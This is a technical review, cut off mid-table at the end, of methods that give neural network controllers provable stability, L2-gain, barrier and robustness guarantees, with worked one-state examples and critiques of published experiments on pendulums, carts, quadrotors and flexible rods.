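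1. A semidefinite program finds a linear controller Kx and a matrix P such that xᵀPx proves the requirement under the worst disturbance.
2. At each state, P determines the set of allowed actions. Kx always belongs to it, so the set is never empty.
3. The network adds a correction to Kx, and the last layer projects the sum onto the set.
4. Training differentiates through the projection to adjust the weights.

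Their main experiments require stability with a minimum rate of decay. The disturbance w is unknown but satisfies |w| ≤ |Cx + Du| for known matrices C and D. When D = 0, the allowed set is a half-space and the formula above applies. Otherwise its boundary is generally curved, and an iterative solver has to find the nearest point. A gain limit makes the allowed set an ellipsoid, the many-input version of the interval from −5.73 to −2.27.

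Donti and colleagues simulated a pole on a cart, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a small power grid, and two randomly generated plants with five states each. They tested each controller under ordinary conditions and against an adversary that chose permitted disturbances to maximise the loss. The table gives the average quadratic loss, where lower is better.

| Plant | PPO, ordinary | Robust linear, ordinary | Projected PPO, ordinary | PPO, adversary | Robust linear, adversary | Projected PPO, adversary |
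|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, D = 0 | 21 | 253 | 33 | unstable | 1,009 | 2,321 |
| Random, D ≠ 0 | 82 | 199 | 80 | unstable | 1,900 | 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 172.1 | 42.2 | 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 137.6 | 64.8 | 26.5 |
| Power grid | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 | unstable | 0.99 | 8.91 |

The projected controller was stable everywhere and beat the robust linear controller on all five plants under ordinary conditions. Against the adversary, it did worse than the linear controller on two of them, by a factor of nine on the power grid. The certificate guarantees that the state decays, but it doesn't limit the loss while it decays.

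Donti and colleagues' test of the gain limit is less informative, because no method became unstable. The best controller was a network trained without projection by a planner that knew the plant's equations. Its loss was 88 under ordinary conditions and 112 against the adversary, compared with 116 and 147 for the same planner with projection, and 165 and 206 for the robust linear controller. The paper reports losses rather than gains, so readers can't tell from the results whether the unprojected network broke the limit.

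The half-space formula adds little computation. On the random plant with D = 0, projecting with this formula lengthened PPO training from 102 to 115 minutes. With D ≠ 0, projecting with the iterative solver lengthened it from 101 minutes to over 19 hours.

The certificate must also be valid for the plant. The cart-pole and quadrotor are nonlinear, so Donti and colleagues treated the error of a linear model as part of the disturbance w. They calculated a bound on this error using a grid of points near the equilibrium, and acknowledged that such bounds may be slightly inexact.

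The theory also assumes that the controller updates its action continuously. In the one-state example, the action −300 is allowed at x = 1, but holding it for a hundredth of a second moves the state to −2. Donti and colleagues therefore had to choose a short enough time step for each plant.

### Using the plant's nonlinearity

Treating a known nonlinearity as an unknown disturbance can rule out good actions. Suppose the plant is x' = x − x³ + u + d. The cubic term pulls the state towards zero. With S = x²/2, the exact condition is xu ≤ −3x² + x⁴, which allows u = −2 at x = 1. A designer who knows only that the cubic term is at most |x| in size for |x| ≤ 1 must assume that it may push the state away from zero. The condition then becomes xu ≤ −4x², which rules out u = −2 at x = 1.

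Urieli (2024), in *Non-Linear H∞ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies*, extends the projection to plants that a polynomial model can approximate. An adjustable gain limit lets the designer trade robustness against average performance. In the procedure described in a patent application, *Vehicle Control Systems Including Neural Network Control Policies with Non-Linear H-Infinity Robustness* (2026), the designer takes a known polynomial model or fits one to data. A solver then looks for a matrix P that satisfies a state-dependent matrix inequality, writing polynomials as sums of squares to prove that they are never negative. P defines the allowed actions, as before, and the designer can repeat the procedure for gain limits from 0.1 to 1 and compare the trained networks. Urieli describes the experiments as ongoing, so how much reward the larger set of actions brings is still unknown.

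### Keeping the state out of forbidden regions

Most safety filters enforce a different requirement, which is that the plant must never enter certain states. A car must stay in its lane, for example, and a drone must stay below the ceiling. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The filter allows an action only if

h' ≥ −a·h

for a chosen constant a > 0. The state may approach the edge, but ever more slowly, and at the edge h cannot fall any further.

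Suppose the one-state plant must stay between −1 and 1, and |d| never exceeds 0.5. The two barriers are 1 − x and 1 + x. With a = 2 and the worst disturbance, they allow every u between −3x − 1.5 and −3x + 1.5. At x = 1, u must be −1.5 or lower, and −1.5 is just enough to cancel the plant's growth and the disturbance. At x = 0.5, u can be zero, whereas the gain filter would require −1.5.

The barrier filter can keep the state within its limit without giving the loop a finite L2 gain. If the controller always proposes u = 0, the filter leaves that action unchanged until x reaches 0.5, then pushes just enough to keep the state within the limit. After a brief disturbance to the right, however weak, the state drifts to 0.75 and stays there. The output then has infinite energy, so the loop has no finite L2 gain. The gain filter bounds the gain but can let the state break its limit. Under u = −3x,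 for example, a steady disturbance of 4 holds the state at 2.

A state limit applies at each moment separately, while a gain limit compares whole signals. A designer who wants both can intersect the two sets of actions. In this example the intersection is never empty, because u = −3x belongs to both sets.

Both filters need the state as an input. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low and the network proposes u = 0, the barrier filter pushes too weakly and a steady disturbance of 0.5 drives the state to 1.15. Requiring an extra push of 0.3 on each side corrects for a sensor error of this size but leaves fewer actions to choose from. In the pendulum example of Junnarkar and colleagues, the controller measures only the angle, so the filter would first need an estimate of the velocity and a bound on its error, neither of which their projected networks need.

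### Making sure that an allowed action exists

Actuator limits can leave the filter with no safe action to choose. If |u| is limited to 1 in the barrier example, no permitted action at x = 1 provides the required −1.5. The filter must then keep the state within the smaller range from −0.5 to 0.5, where a push of 1 is always enough. Such a range is called control-invariant, meaning some permitted action can always keep the state inside it.

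Finding a control-invariant set is harder when the plant has momentum. A cart 10 metres from a wall, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s every second, needs 9 metres to stop from 6 m/s. From 7 m/s it needs 12.25 metres, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter does. A barrier based only on the distance to the wall is therefore not valid.

In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a barrier filter they used for comparison, which took the state limits directly as barriers. Its optimisation often had no solution near those limits, and the filter let through an average of 44 violations on a cart-pole and 17,502 on a four-legged robot. They say more tuning might improve the filter.

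Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger's predictive safety filter searches for a whole plan instead of a single action. The plan must start as close as possible to the proposed action, respect all limits and end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. The filter applies the plan's first action and then plans again. If a later search fails, the filter can follow the rest of the previous plan. Suppose the cart is moving at 6 m/s and the proposed action is to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The filter would reduce the acceleration to about 1.3 m/s², the highest value that still leaves room to brake. The plans come from a model, so the filter needs a bound on the model's error. The search must also finish within each time step.

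*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) replaces the search for a plan with a trained backup controller. The method, PS2-RL, starts with a small region around an equilibrium, inside which a linear controller can provably keep the plant. Reinforcement learning then trains the backup to reach this region from outside, safely and quickly. A run earns βᴺ if it arrives after N steps without a violation, and 0 otherwise, with β slightly below 1.

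At every decision the computer simulates the backup from the current state and calculates how a change in that state would alter the safety margins along the simulated run and at its end. The filter then applies the barrier condition to all these margins, which gives a list of linear inequalities in u. The backup's own action always satisfies them, so an allowed action exists as long as the plant starts in a state from which the backup can recover. The backup network needs no separate proof, because the simulation checks whether it succeeds from the current state. Improving the backup only lets it recover from more states, which leaves the main controller more freedom.

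Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a simulated wheeled vehicle with three state variables and a quadrotor with ten. The vehicle's reference path swings 2.5 metres to each side, but its lane ends at 1.8 metres. The quadrotor's reference path is a vertical loop whose top lies half a metre above the ceiling it must stay below. A safe controller therefore has to deviate from both paths. The table shows the tracking error and the share of safe runs, over ten random seeds with 1,000 test runs each.

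| Method | Vehicle error (m) | Vehicle, safe runs | Quadrotor error (m) | Quadrotor, safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fixed penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| Barrier filter | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Switch to a backup | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
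| PS2-RL, trained backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

Training the backup roughly halved the error on both tasks. On the quadrotor, the trained backup recovers from 84% of task-relevant states, up from 60% before training, and from 69% of those near the ceiling, up from 36%. The barrier filter's error was large there because its condition could use only the thrust and not the rotation.

Training the main quadrotor controller took 12.75 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls to the ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 but increased training time by only 13%.

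The guarantee assumes an exact model and no disturbances, and Yun and colleagues haven't tested the method on hardware. The method checks the simulated backup run only at a finite number of moments, so the proof for the moments in between needs smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate.

### How a filter affects learning

A network can come to depend on its filter. In the one-state example with cost u², a network that always proposes u = 0 is already optimal behind the gain filter, because the filter turns its proposal into −3x. Without the filter, x grows without limit. Yun and colleagues saw this dependence in the quadrotor task, where no run was safe when they removed the filter after training.

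Training without the filter and adding it afterwards avoids the dependence, but in Yun and colleagues' test this made tracking 41 to 45% worse, because the network had learned to fly manoeuvres that the filter blocked. Like Donti and colleagues, they therefore treat the filter as a permanent part of the controller, so it must run whenever the machine operates.

Filters can also remove the network's learning signal. At x = 1 the gain filter changes proposals of −1 and −2 to −3, so both earn the same reward and the derivative of the reward with respect to the proposal is zero. PPO has a similar problem if it treats the filter as part of the plant, because the reward no longer depends on which forbidden action the network proposed.

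With several inputs, projection onto a half-space removes the learning signal only in the direction η, so the network can still learn to move along the boundary. A filter that switches to a fixed fallback action removes the signal in every direction. The designer can restore some of it by subtracting a small multiple of |u − û|² from the reward, which draws forbidden proposals back towards the allowed set.

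Cao and colleagues avoid the sudden switch by blending the two actions. Their method, AutoSafe, applies

u = (1 − λ)û + λu_safe,

where u_safe comes from a linear fallback controller. The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge:

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

The network also learns p, which sets how late the fallback takes over. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 and 0.007 for p = 10. Blending also multiplies the exploration noise by 1 − λ, so the controller experiments less as it nears the edge.

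They compared AutoSafe with a filter that switches abruptly to the same fallback. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Task | Return, switching | Return, AutoSafe | Violations, switching | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose control | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

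The quadrotor result is by far the clearest. Switching did slightly better on glucose control, and the difference on the four-legged robot is small compared with the spread between seeds.

A separate cart-pole test supports the explanation that switching disrupts learning. When the target position was 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the point the fallback steers to, the switching filter's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps and the errors in the estimated rewards rose sharply, while AutoSafe kept improving. AutoSafe also trained safely on a real cart-pole in three runs, with a Raspberry Pi choosing actions 50 times a second.

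Blending keeps the state from leaving a region, but it would not enforce a gain limit. Near x = 0 the margin is close to 1 and λ is close to 0, so a proposed action of −2x reaches the one-state plant almost unchanged, even though the gain limit requires a push of at least 3|x| there too.

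## How much reward does the guarantee cost?

Every method described so far rules out some controllers, which may earn more reward than the ones it allows. The one-state example shows three separate causes of lost reward. The cost is u², and each run starts from x(0) = 1.

| Controller u = −kx | k | Control cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that stabilises the plant | 2 | 2.00 |
| Cheapest with a gain of at most 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
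| Cheapest that the storage function x² can certify | 3.5 | 2.45 |
| Result of training that stops too soon, for example | 4 | 2.67 |

The requirement itself costs 0.25, the conservatism of this certificate adds 0.20, and imperfect training adds another 0.22.

The choice of baseline matters as much as these differences. If the baseline controller need not be stable, k = 0 incurs no penalty, and the reward lost to the requirement rises from 0.25 to 2.25. The experiments of Junnarkar and colleagues resemble this second comparison, because their rewards favour controllers that hardly act.

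### The two simulations

Junnarkar and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum, half a metre long with a mass of 0.15 kg, and for a cart with a flexible metal rod fixed upright on it. The rod is one metre long and has a 0.1 kg mass on top.

| | Pendulum | Flexible rod |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Angle | Position of the rod's tip |
| Control input | Torque | Force on the cart |
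| Reward per step | −u²/200 | exp(−xᵀx) + exp(−u²) |
| Requirement | Stability | L2 gain of at most 0.99 |
| Starting states | Up to 108° from upright, up to 2 rad/s | Cart up to 1 m from the target, tip up to 0.44 m out of line |
| Length of a run | 201 steps of 0.01 s | 2,000 steps of 0.001 s |

In both cases the certified network had two memory states and 16 tanh units. Junnarkar and colleagues compared it with a certified linear controller that had the same number of memory states and the same training algorithm. They also trained two networks without a requirement. One had the same structure as the certified network, and the other was a feedforward network with two layers of 19 units and about as many parameters as the certified network. They trained a further network, with the certified network's structure, using the eigenvalue penalty instead of projections. They trained each controller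 three times, with different random seeds.

### A tenth of the effort on the pendulum

The certified network ended with a tenth of the linear controller's torque penalty. Starting from 57 degrees, the best certified network used less torque than the best linear controller but took longer to bring the pendulum upright. The reward penalised only torque, so training did not favour speed.

Without a requirement, the lowest possible cost is zero, and the unconstrained networks came close to it by applying no torque. The certified network's cost is therefore the sum of all three losses, and it is a tenth of the linear controller's cost.

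Some of that low cost may have come from failed runs. A run ended if the pendulum swung past the hanging position or turned faster than 8 rad/s, and the remaining steps added nothing to its cost. Released at 57 degrees without any torque, the pendulum reaches one of these limits in well under a second. The stability proof doesn't guarantee that the angle stays in range from every starting state used in training. The paper gives average costs but not the number of runs that ended early. In their 2022 paper, Junnarkar and colleagues had instead rewarded each step with 4 − u², and they explain that they included the constant to avoid rewarding runs for ending early.

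The tenfold difference also depends on how well the linear controller was trained. For small signals tanh(v) is almost equal to v, so near the upright position the certified network behaves like a linear controller with two memory states, which the same certificate also covers. Any advantage over the best certified linear controller must therefore come from large motions. The starting angles are large enough to allow such an advantage, but a linear controller that was still far from its optimum after training would produce a similar difference.

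### Close to the unconstrained network on the rod

The flexible-rod reward is at most 2 per step, or 4,000 per run. The feedforward network earned the most, followed by the unconstrained network with memory. The certified network was close behind and earned far more than the certified linear controller. In a test run starting one metre from the target, the certified network used less force than the linear controller and converged in a similar time.

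The gain limit is slightly looser than the 0.99 the paper states. Junnarkar and colleagues print a supply rate that is a multiple of 0.99|d|² − |e|², which certifies a gain of √0.99, or about 0.995. A limit of 0.99 would need the coefficient 0.99², or about 0.980. The half-percent difference doesn't affect the comparison with the linear controller, which was trained under the same supply rate.

A bigger question is how well the rewards measure control. A controller that never pushes the cart receives the whole second term, exp(−u²) = 1, at every step, which adds up to 2,000, half the maximum. A constant force of 2 N reduces this term to 0.02. If the cart stayed where it started, with the rod straight, the first term would add about 0.75 per step on average, bringing the total to roughly 3,500. The real cart drifts and the rod moves, so a controller that does nothing would receive somewhat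 less. Junnarkar and colleagues report that neither unconstrained network stabilised the system, and they blame the strong incentive for low effort.

So the unconstrained networks set a high standard for reward, but they are not a usable alternative. Earning nearly as much reward while meeting a gain limit is a good result for the certified network. It would be more informative to know how much an unconstrained network earns when the reward makes stabilising the cart worthwhile.

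### The price of a disk margin

In the paper on stability margins, Junnarkar and colleagues used the same rod, reward and starting states, but replaced the gain limit with a disk margin of α = 0.353, proved for the rigid model. The approximate rewards over three runs were as follows:

| Controller | Disk margin guaranteed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | No | 3,000 |
| Unconstrained network with memory | No | 3,000 |
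| Certified network | Yes | 2,250 |
| Certified linear controller | Yes | 1,500 |

By these figures, requiring the margin reduces the reward by a quarter with a network and by half with a linear controller. Junnarkar and colleagues describe the ordering as a typical trade-off between performance and robustness. But much of the apparent loss from robustness comes from moving the cart at all. A controller that does nothing earns at least 2,000, while the certified linear controller earns less than that and the certified network not much more.

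The table also helps explain why the unconstrained network with memory earned less than the feedforward one in the gain experiment. Junnarkar and colleagues suggest that networks with memory are harder to train or that this one suffered from having no offsets. The network with memory also had no offsets in the disk-margin experiment, yet it matched the feedforward network. Both networks had twice the learning rate in that experiment, so slow or unstable training is the likelier explanation. If so, the small gap in reward between the certified network and the unconstrained network with memory understates the reward lost to the guarantee, and the feedforward network is the better baseline.

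### Losses from training

Junnarkar and colleagues varied three settings on the pendulum. The table gives the average cost over the last tenth of training as a fraction of the maximum possible cost, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Setting | Value | Mean cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 16 (standard) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 32 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
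| Updates per projection step | 1 (standard) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 20 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Conditioning parameter | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 1.5 (standard) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The standard configuration appears three times in the table, with reward losses of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03. Differences of that size are evidently noise, so the table shows no sign that enforcing the requirement on every fifth update does harm, though enforcing it on every twentieth clearly does.

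When the network grew from eight activation functions to 32, the measured cost rose from below 0.005 to 0.27. The larger network can reproduce any smaller one by leaving the other 24 functions unconnected, and the smaller network's certificate extends to it. The lowest certified cost therefore cannot rise with size, so difficulty in training must account for the whole increase. Junnarkar and colleagues also attribute the increase to unstable training.

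The controller with 32 activation functions needed more computation than the one with 16, yet its cost was five times as high. This loss of performance is a worse obstacle to scaling than computing time. Retuning might recover some of it, since a lower learning rate (10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ on the pendulum) had already steadied the certified network on the rod.

The effect of the conditioning parameter, which replaces the off-diagonal 1 in the projection, is harder to interpret. Raising it rules out some valid certificates, so the larger loss of reward at 2.0 could come from a smaller set of controllers, poorer training within that set, or both.

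On the rod, the penalty method earned about a quarter of the certified network's reward, and this shortfall also arose in training. Both networks had the same structure and passed the same check at the end, and the penalty method could also adjust the multiplier for the plant's uncertain block, which the projections held fixed. Its best attainable reward was therefore at least as high as with the projections.

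### What does the certificate itself cost?

None of these comparisons separates the requirement's effect on reward from the certificate's, because the certified and unconstrained networks differ in both. Each network also has its own training losses.

The certificate probably affects reward. On the pendulum, the sector bound allows sin θ to be as large as θ. At 108 degrees, the edge of the starting range, this allows gravity to pull about twice as hard as it does in the simulation. A certified controller must therefore handle a pendulum that is much harder to hold up than the simulated one, which may take torque the real task doesn't need.

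The 2022 paper by Junnarkar and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect. They compared an equilibrium network, whose activation functions can feed back into one another, with the ordinary recurrent controller of Gu and colleagues. The task was again an inverted pendulum, but with ten times the friction and starting angles of at most 54 degrees. The equilibrium network earned slightly more reward with four activation functions than the ordinary controller did with eight.

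Junnarkar and colleagues credit the improvement to both the richer network and the better convex condition, but their experiment changes the two together. It also changes the description of gravity, allowing θ − sin θ to lie between 0 and 2θ for the equilibrium network but only between 0 and 1.213θ for the other. The tighter description should have favoured the other network, which still did worse. The new method as a whole therefore looks better, but how much of the improvement comes from the less conservative condition remains unknown.

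More recent work tries to remove this source of loss. *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers*, a Berkeley dissertation, combines training guided by counterexamples with a branch-and-bound check. The check handles known nonlinearities such as tanh and sine directly, and uses integral quadratic constraints only for the uncertain parts of the plant. The dissertation also proposes integral polynomial constraints, which describe a known nonlinearity with polynomials of degree higher than two.

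*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together, again for dissipativity under uncertainty. It uses quadratic constraints that hold at every moment and leaves integral ones for future work. The uncertain block in the rod's design model satisfies its inequality only as an integral over time, so this method still cannot handle the rod. The pendulum has no such block, and training on it with the same reward and network but each kind of certificate in turn would give a direct estimate of how much the sector inequalities reduce the reward.

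### Missing comparisons

Varying the gain limit could show how much the requirement reduces reward. If the certified reward hardly changed as the limit rose from 0.99 to 2 and then to 5, the reduction would be small. Junnarkar and colleagues point out that α can be tuned to trade reward for robustness, but they report a single value. A sweep would still not separate the effect of the requirement from that of its certificate, because a looser limit also leaves more room for a conservative proof.

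The experiments also lack a strong nonlinear baseline, such as nonlinear model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan using the plant's equations and applies its first input. Such a baseline would indicate how much reward a stabilising controller can earn on these tasks, though it would need an estimate of the unmeasured states and would not automatically satisfy the gain limit. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the certified networks are near the best stabilising controller or merely better than a poorly trained linear one.

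Three seeds are enough to establish a tenfold difference but not a small one. One plant has two states and the other has four. The learning rates differ between controllers, and on the pendulum the linear controller's rate is ten times the certified network's. Junnarkar and colleagues say they chose the higher rate because the linear controller converged faster with no loss of performance.

The most useful addition would be a test with a reward that already favours good control. The second example in the 2022 paper uses such a reward, which falls as the pendulum moves away from upright. Junnarkar and colleagues compared a controller certified for a learned neural network model of the pendulum with one certified for the true equations, and the two earned similar rewards. They did not train a network without a guarantee on that task, so the example does not show how much reward is lost by requiring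 the guarantee when the reward itself favours keeping the pendulum upright.

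## Does the guarantee hold on the real plant?

A certificate proves the requirement for every plant that the design model describes. The guarantee holds in practice only if the real plant is one of these and the sensor, computer and actuator work as the proof assumes. The table shows what happens to the one-state loop with u = −3x, whose proven gain is 0.5, when one assumption is broken at a time.

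| The proof assumes | Suppose instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The coefficient of x is 1 | It is 1.5 | The gain rises to 0.67 |
| The sensor is exact | It reads 20% low | The gain rises to 0.71 |
| The input acts at once | It arrives 0.3 s late | The gain rises to 0.98 |
| The controller updates continuously | It updates every 0.7 s | The loop is unstable |
| The actuator can deliver any input | Its limit is 3 | x can grow without limit once it passes 3 |

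A designer who expects such an error can include it in the design model, though this usually reduces the reward. The dangerous errors are those the designer left out or underestimated.

### Covering a flexible rod with a rigid model

In the rod experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues had to make a rigid model cover a plant that bends. They compared the two models by their transfer functions. At s = iω, a transfer function gives the factor by which a plant scales and shifts a sine wave of frequency ω. Let Gr be the transfer function of the rigid model, from the force on the cart to the position of the tip, and let Gf be that of the flexible one. The design model allows every plant of the form

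Gr(s) + Δ(s)/s, with |Δ| at most 0.1 at every frequency.

To test whether this family includes the flexible rod, we solve for the Δ it would need. The paper gives no value for one of the masses. If it is 0.1 kg, like the mass on the tip, the answer is

Δ(s) = s(Gf(s) − Gr(s)) = −0.099s / (0.105s² + 0.9s + K),

where K depends on the rod's stiffness. For slow signals Δ is close to zero, because the rod moves as one piece. It is largest at the resonance, where 0.105s² and K cancel, and its size there is 0.099/0.9, or about 0.11.

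That is slightly more than 0.1. Junnarkar and colleagues state that the flexible model lies within the bounds and support this with a plot, but a 10% excess at a narrow peak would be hard to see on the plot's logarithmic scale. Their claim is correct if the missing mass is at least 0.24 kg. If the mass is smaller, the proof does not quite cover the flexible rod, although the certified controllers may well still meet the gain limit on it.

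The stiffness affects only the peak's frequency, but halving the damping term (the 0.9) would double the peak's height to 0.22. The guarantee therefore depends on a good estimate of the damping. The guarantee also covers only the rigid model's performance output, which contains a position and a velocity, so it does not directly limit how far the rod bends.

### Which starting angles does the sine bound cover?

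The pendulum's stability proof applies only to angles between −π and π, because it relies on a sector bound on sin θ that holds only in that range. As in Yin and colleagues' method, the proof covers every run that starts in an ellipsoid S = {x : xᵀPx ≤ c}, provided the ellipsoid contains only angles in that range.

The training runs started up to 108 degrees from upright, at up to 2 rad/s. Whether the ellipsoid contains all these states depends on P. Suppose we leave out the controller's memory and take S = θ² + ω², where ω is now the angular velocity. The largest ellipsoid then has c = π², or about 9.9, and the most extreme starting state has S = 7.6, so the proof covers it. If instead S = θ² + 2ω², the same state has S = 11.6 and falls outside.

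A gain limit also lets S grow by as much as the supply rate allows, so a strong enough disturbance can push the pendulum out of the range wherever it starts.

In their 2022 paper, Junnarkar and colleagues avoided the restriction by bounding θ − sin θ between 0 and 2θ, which holds at every angle. The guarantee must then cover a much larger family of plants, including some in which gravity pulls the pendulum towards upright.

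### Time steps and actuator limits

A digital controller measures the plant's output, calculates the plant's input and holds that input constant until the next step. Junnarkar and colleagues simulate the plant and the controller separately over each step, with the inputs to both held constant, and note that the continuous-time proof does not guarantee dissipativity in such a simulation. Their steps are short, 0.01 s for the pendulum and 0.001 s for the rod, so the simulation differs little from the continuous-time system as long as the controller is slow compared with the step.

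But a projection can produce a controller whose memory changes very fast. For example, the memory equation m' = −300m is stable, yet the Runge–Kutta method they use would multiply m by 1.375 at every 0.01 s step.

A discrete-time proof, like the one in the 2022 paper, accounts for the held input but applies to a discretised plant. That paper's pendulum model uses Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the state. For the one-state loop with a step of 0.8 s, Euler's method multiplies x by −0.6 at each step, so x appears to settle. The true factor for the plant with a held input is −1.45, so x diverges. With a step of 0.01 s, the two factors differ by only 0.0001.

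The continuous-time proof also does not cover actuator limits. In the rod experiment, the training simulator limited the force to 20 N, but the proof and the final tests had no limit. The force stayed below 20 N in the test runs the paper shows, but the gain bound covers disturbances of any size, and a large enough disturbance would require more than 20 N.

A weaker guarantee can still hold when the actuator is limited. Suppose the one-state plant's actuator can deliver at most 3 in either direction and the disturbance d never exceeds 2 in magnitude. For |x| ≤ 1, the controller u = −3x stays within that limit. At x = 1, the rate of change −2x + d is at most zero, so x cannot rise above 1, and by the same argument it cannot fall below −1. Runs that start between −1 and 1 therefore stay there, and the original proof of the gain bound applies to them.

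### Certifying a region by branch and bound

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, by Neelay Junnarkar, Yasin Sonmez and Murat Arcak, automates this kind of local proof. It works in discrete time with a storage function V and a region V(x) ≤ ρ. For every state in the region, every permitted disturbance and every permitted output of the uncertain block, a computer must verify two conditions:

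1. The next state is also in the region.
2. V grows by no more than the supply rate.

All these quantities are bounded, so the computer can cover their ranges with boxes and check each box, using the actual sine, activation functions and actuator limit instead of sector bounds. Only the uncertain block still needs a quadratic constraint, because it has no formula.

The check uses branch and bound. Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. On the whole interval, x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the expression is at least −0.7, which doesn't prove that it is positive. On a piece from a to a + h, the expression is at least a² − a − h + 0.3, which is never less than 0.05 − h. If we cut the interval into 32 equal pieces, h is 1/32, so this bound is positive on every piece and the proof is complete. The program α,β-CROWN applies the same idea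 to neural networks, with tighter bounds, and examines many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

The storage function no longer has to be quadratic. It has the form

V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + a·tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))),

where ψ is a neural network and a is a constant between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, V is always between half and one and a half times the quadratic function, so it stays positive away from the equilibrium whatever the network's weights.

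Training starts from a controller and a matrix P found with LMIs. The program penalises violations of the two conditions at random points, but these can miss a thin region where a condition fails, so it also follows the gradient towards the worst violation to find counterexamples and trains on them. A third penalty favours a new region that includes states just outside the initial one. After several rounds without a counterexample, the program simulates runs from further out and enlarges the search area to include those that converge. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest ρ it can verify.

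The method maximises the volume of the certified region and has no reward in its training loss, so its results do not show how well a certified controller would score on a task. Adding a reward term would be easy, but the proof comes only after training, so the controllers tried during training would have no certificate.

### What the larger regions mean

Both experiments use a simulated pendulum and a controller that measures angle and velocity. The motor can deliver up to 0.75 N m, 2% more than it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal. The first experiment requires an L2 gain of at most 100, with disturbances of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. The second requires stability when the delivered torque differs from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

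| Method | Area with gain limit (rad · rad/s) | Area with 25% torque error (rad · rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Trained storage function | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Trained controller and storage function | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The final areas are 78 and 10 times those of the LMI method. An ellipse that extends 0.1 rad and 0.5 rad/s from the centre has an area of about 0.16, and one that extends 1 rad and 4 rad/s has an area of about 12.5. The new certificate therefore covers substantial swings, while the LMI certificate has little practical use here.

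Most of the gain comes from the checking method, not from training. For the same controller and storage function, α,β-CROWN certifies 51 times the area in the first experiment, and training adds another 52%. The factor of 78 therefore mostly measures how conservative the sector bounds are for this pendulum, whose motor is so weak that its torque limit matters.

The gain limit of 100 is also very loose. It would allow the largest permitted disturbance, 0.075 N m, to hold the pendulum 7.5 rad from upright, which is more than a full turn. Keeping the state inside the region is a much stricter requirement, so the experiment demonstrates safe operation within that region more than strong disturbance rejection.

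The proof itself has some small gaps. α,β-CROWN can prove only strict inequalities, so it cannot prove the second condition at the equilibrium, where both sides are zero. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak therefore leave out combinations of state, disturbance and uncertainty whose overall size is below about 0.03, which would need a separate proof. They find the box around each region by sampling and add a small margin, so the box is not guaranteed to contain the whole region. The certificate also applies only to an Euler model with steps of 0.01 s, which ignores the effect of acceleration on the angle within a step. For a horizontal pendulum under gravity alone, this effect is about 0.001 rad per step.

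The other drawback is computing time. The LMI check took about two seconds, while training and verification took 32 minutes in the first experiment and 115 in the second. These times are for a loop with only four states, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Learning the plant's own dissipativity

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, look for a storage function and a supply rate for the plant alone, before it has a controller. For the plant x' = x + u, the condition is

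V' ≤ qx² + 2sxu + ru² for every x and u.

The controller then applies the input that minimises the right side, u = −(s/r)x. If this minimum is negative for every nonzero x, V falls along every run and the loop is stable. For example, with V = 3x², q = 6, s = 3 and r = 1, the right side exceeds V' by u², so the condition holds. The controller is u = −3x, and the minimum is −3x².

This controller is also optimal, but for the cost 3x² + u², which follows from the choice of V and the supply rate. For x² + u², the best controller would be u = −2.41x. To obtain a cost the user wants, Wang and colleagues penalise the difference between that cost and the one that follows from V and the supply rate. In larger problems V, q, s and r are neural networks or matrices that depend on the state, and the solver dReal checks the conditions over a bounded region, to a numerical precision of 0.001. A search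 for counterexamples supplies new training points here too.

The table gives the average total cost x² + u² over 30 simulated runs, where x² is the sum of the squared states. The pendulum controller with memory has an extra state of its own.

| Method | Pendulum | Pendulum, with memory | Flexible rod | Stability proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
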